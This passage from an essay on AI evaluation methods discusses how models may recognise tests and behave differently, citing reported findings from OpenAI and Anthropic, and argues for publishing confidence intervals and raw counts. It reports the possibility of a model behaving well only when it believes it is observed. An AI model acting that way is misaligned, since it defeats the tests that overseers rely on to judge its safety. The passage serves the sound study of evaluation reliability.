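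Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI found more signs of such awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. If a model behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested, a million trials without misbehaviour would give a very narrow interval around the wrong rate. Some evidence about risk doesn't come from tests. In September, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after recent incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations.

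A confidence interval doesn't cover all of the uncertainty, but reports should still include it, because the other errors add to chance error rather than replace it. If chance alone could explain a result, readers should know that before they consider prompts and test awareness. Giving them the counts takes little space. Anthropic printed "15/46" and "8/29" in its Opus 4 card, which is enough for anyone to calculate the intervals.
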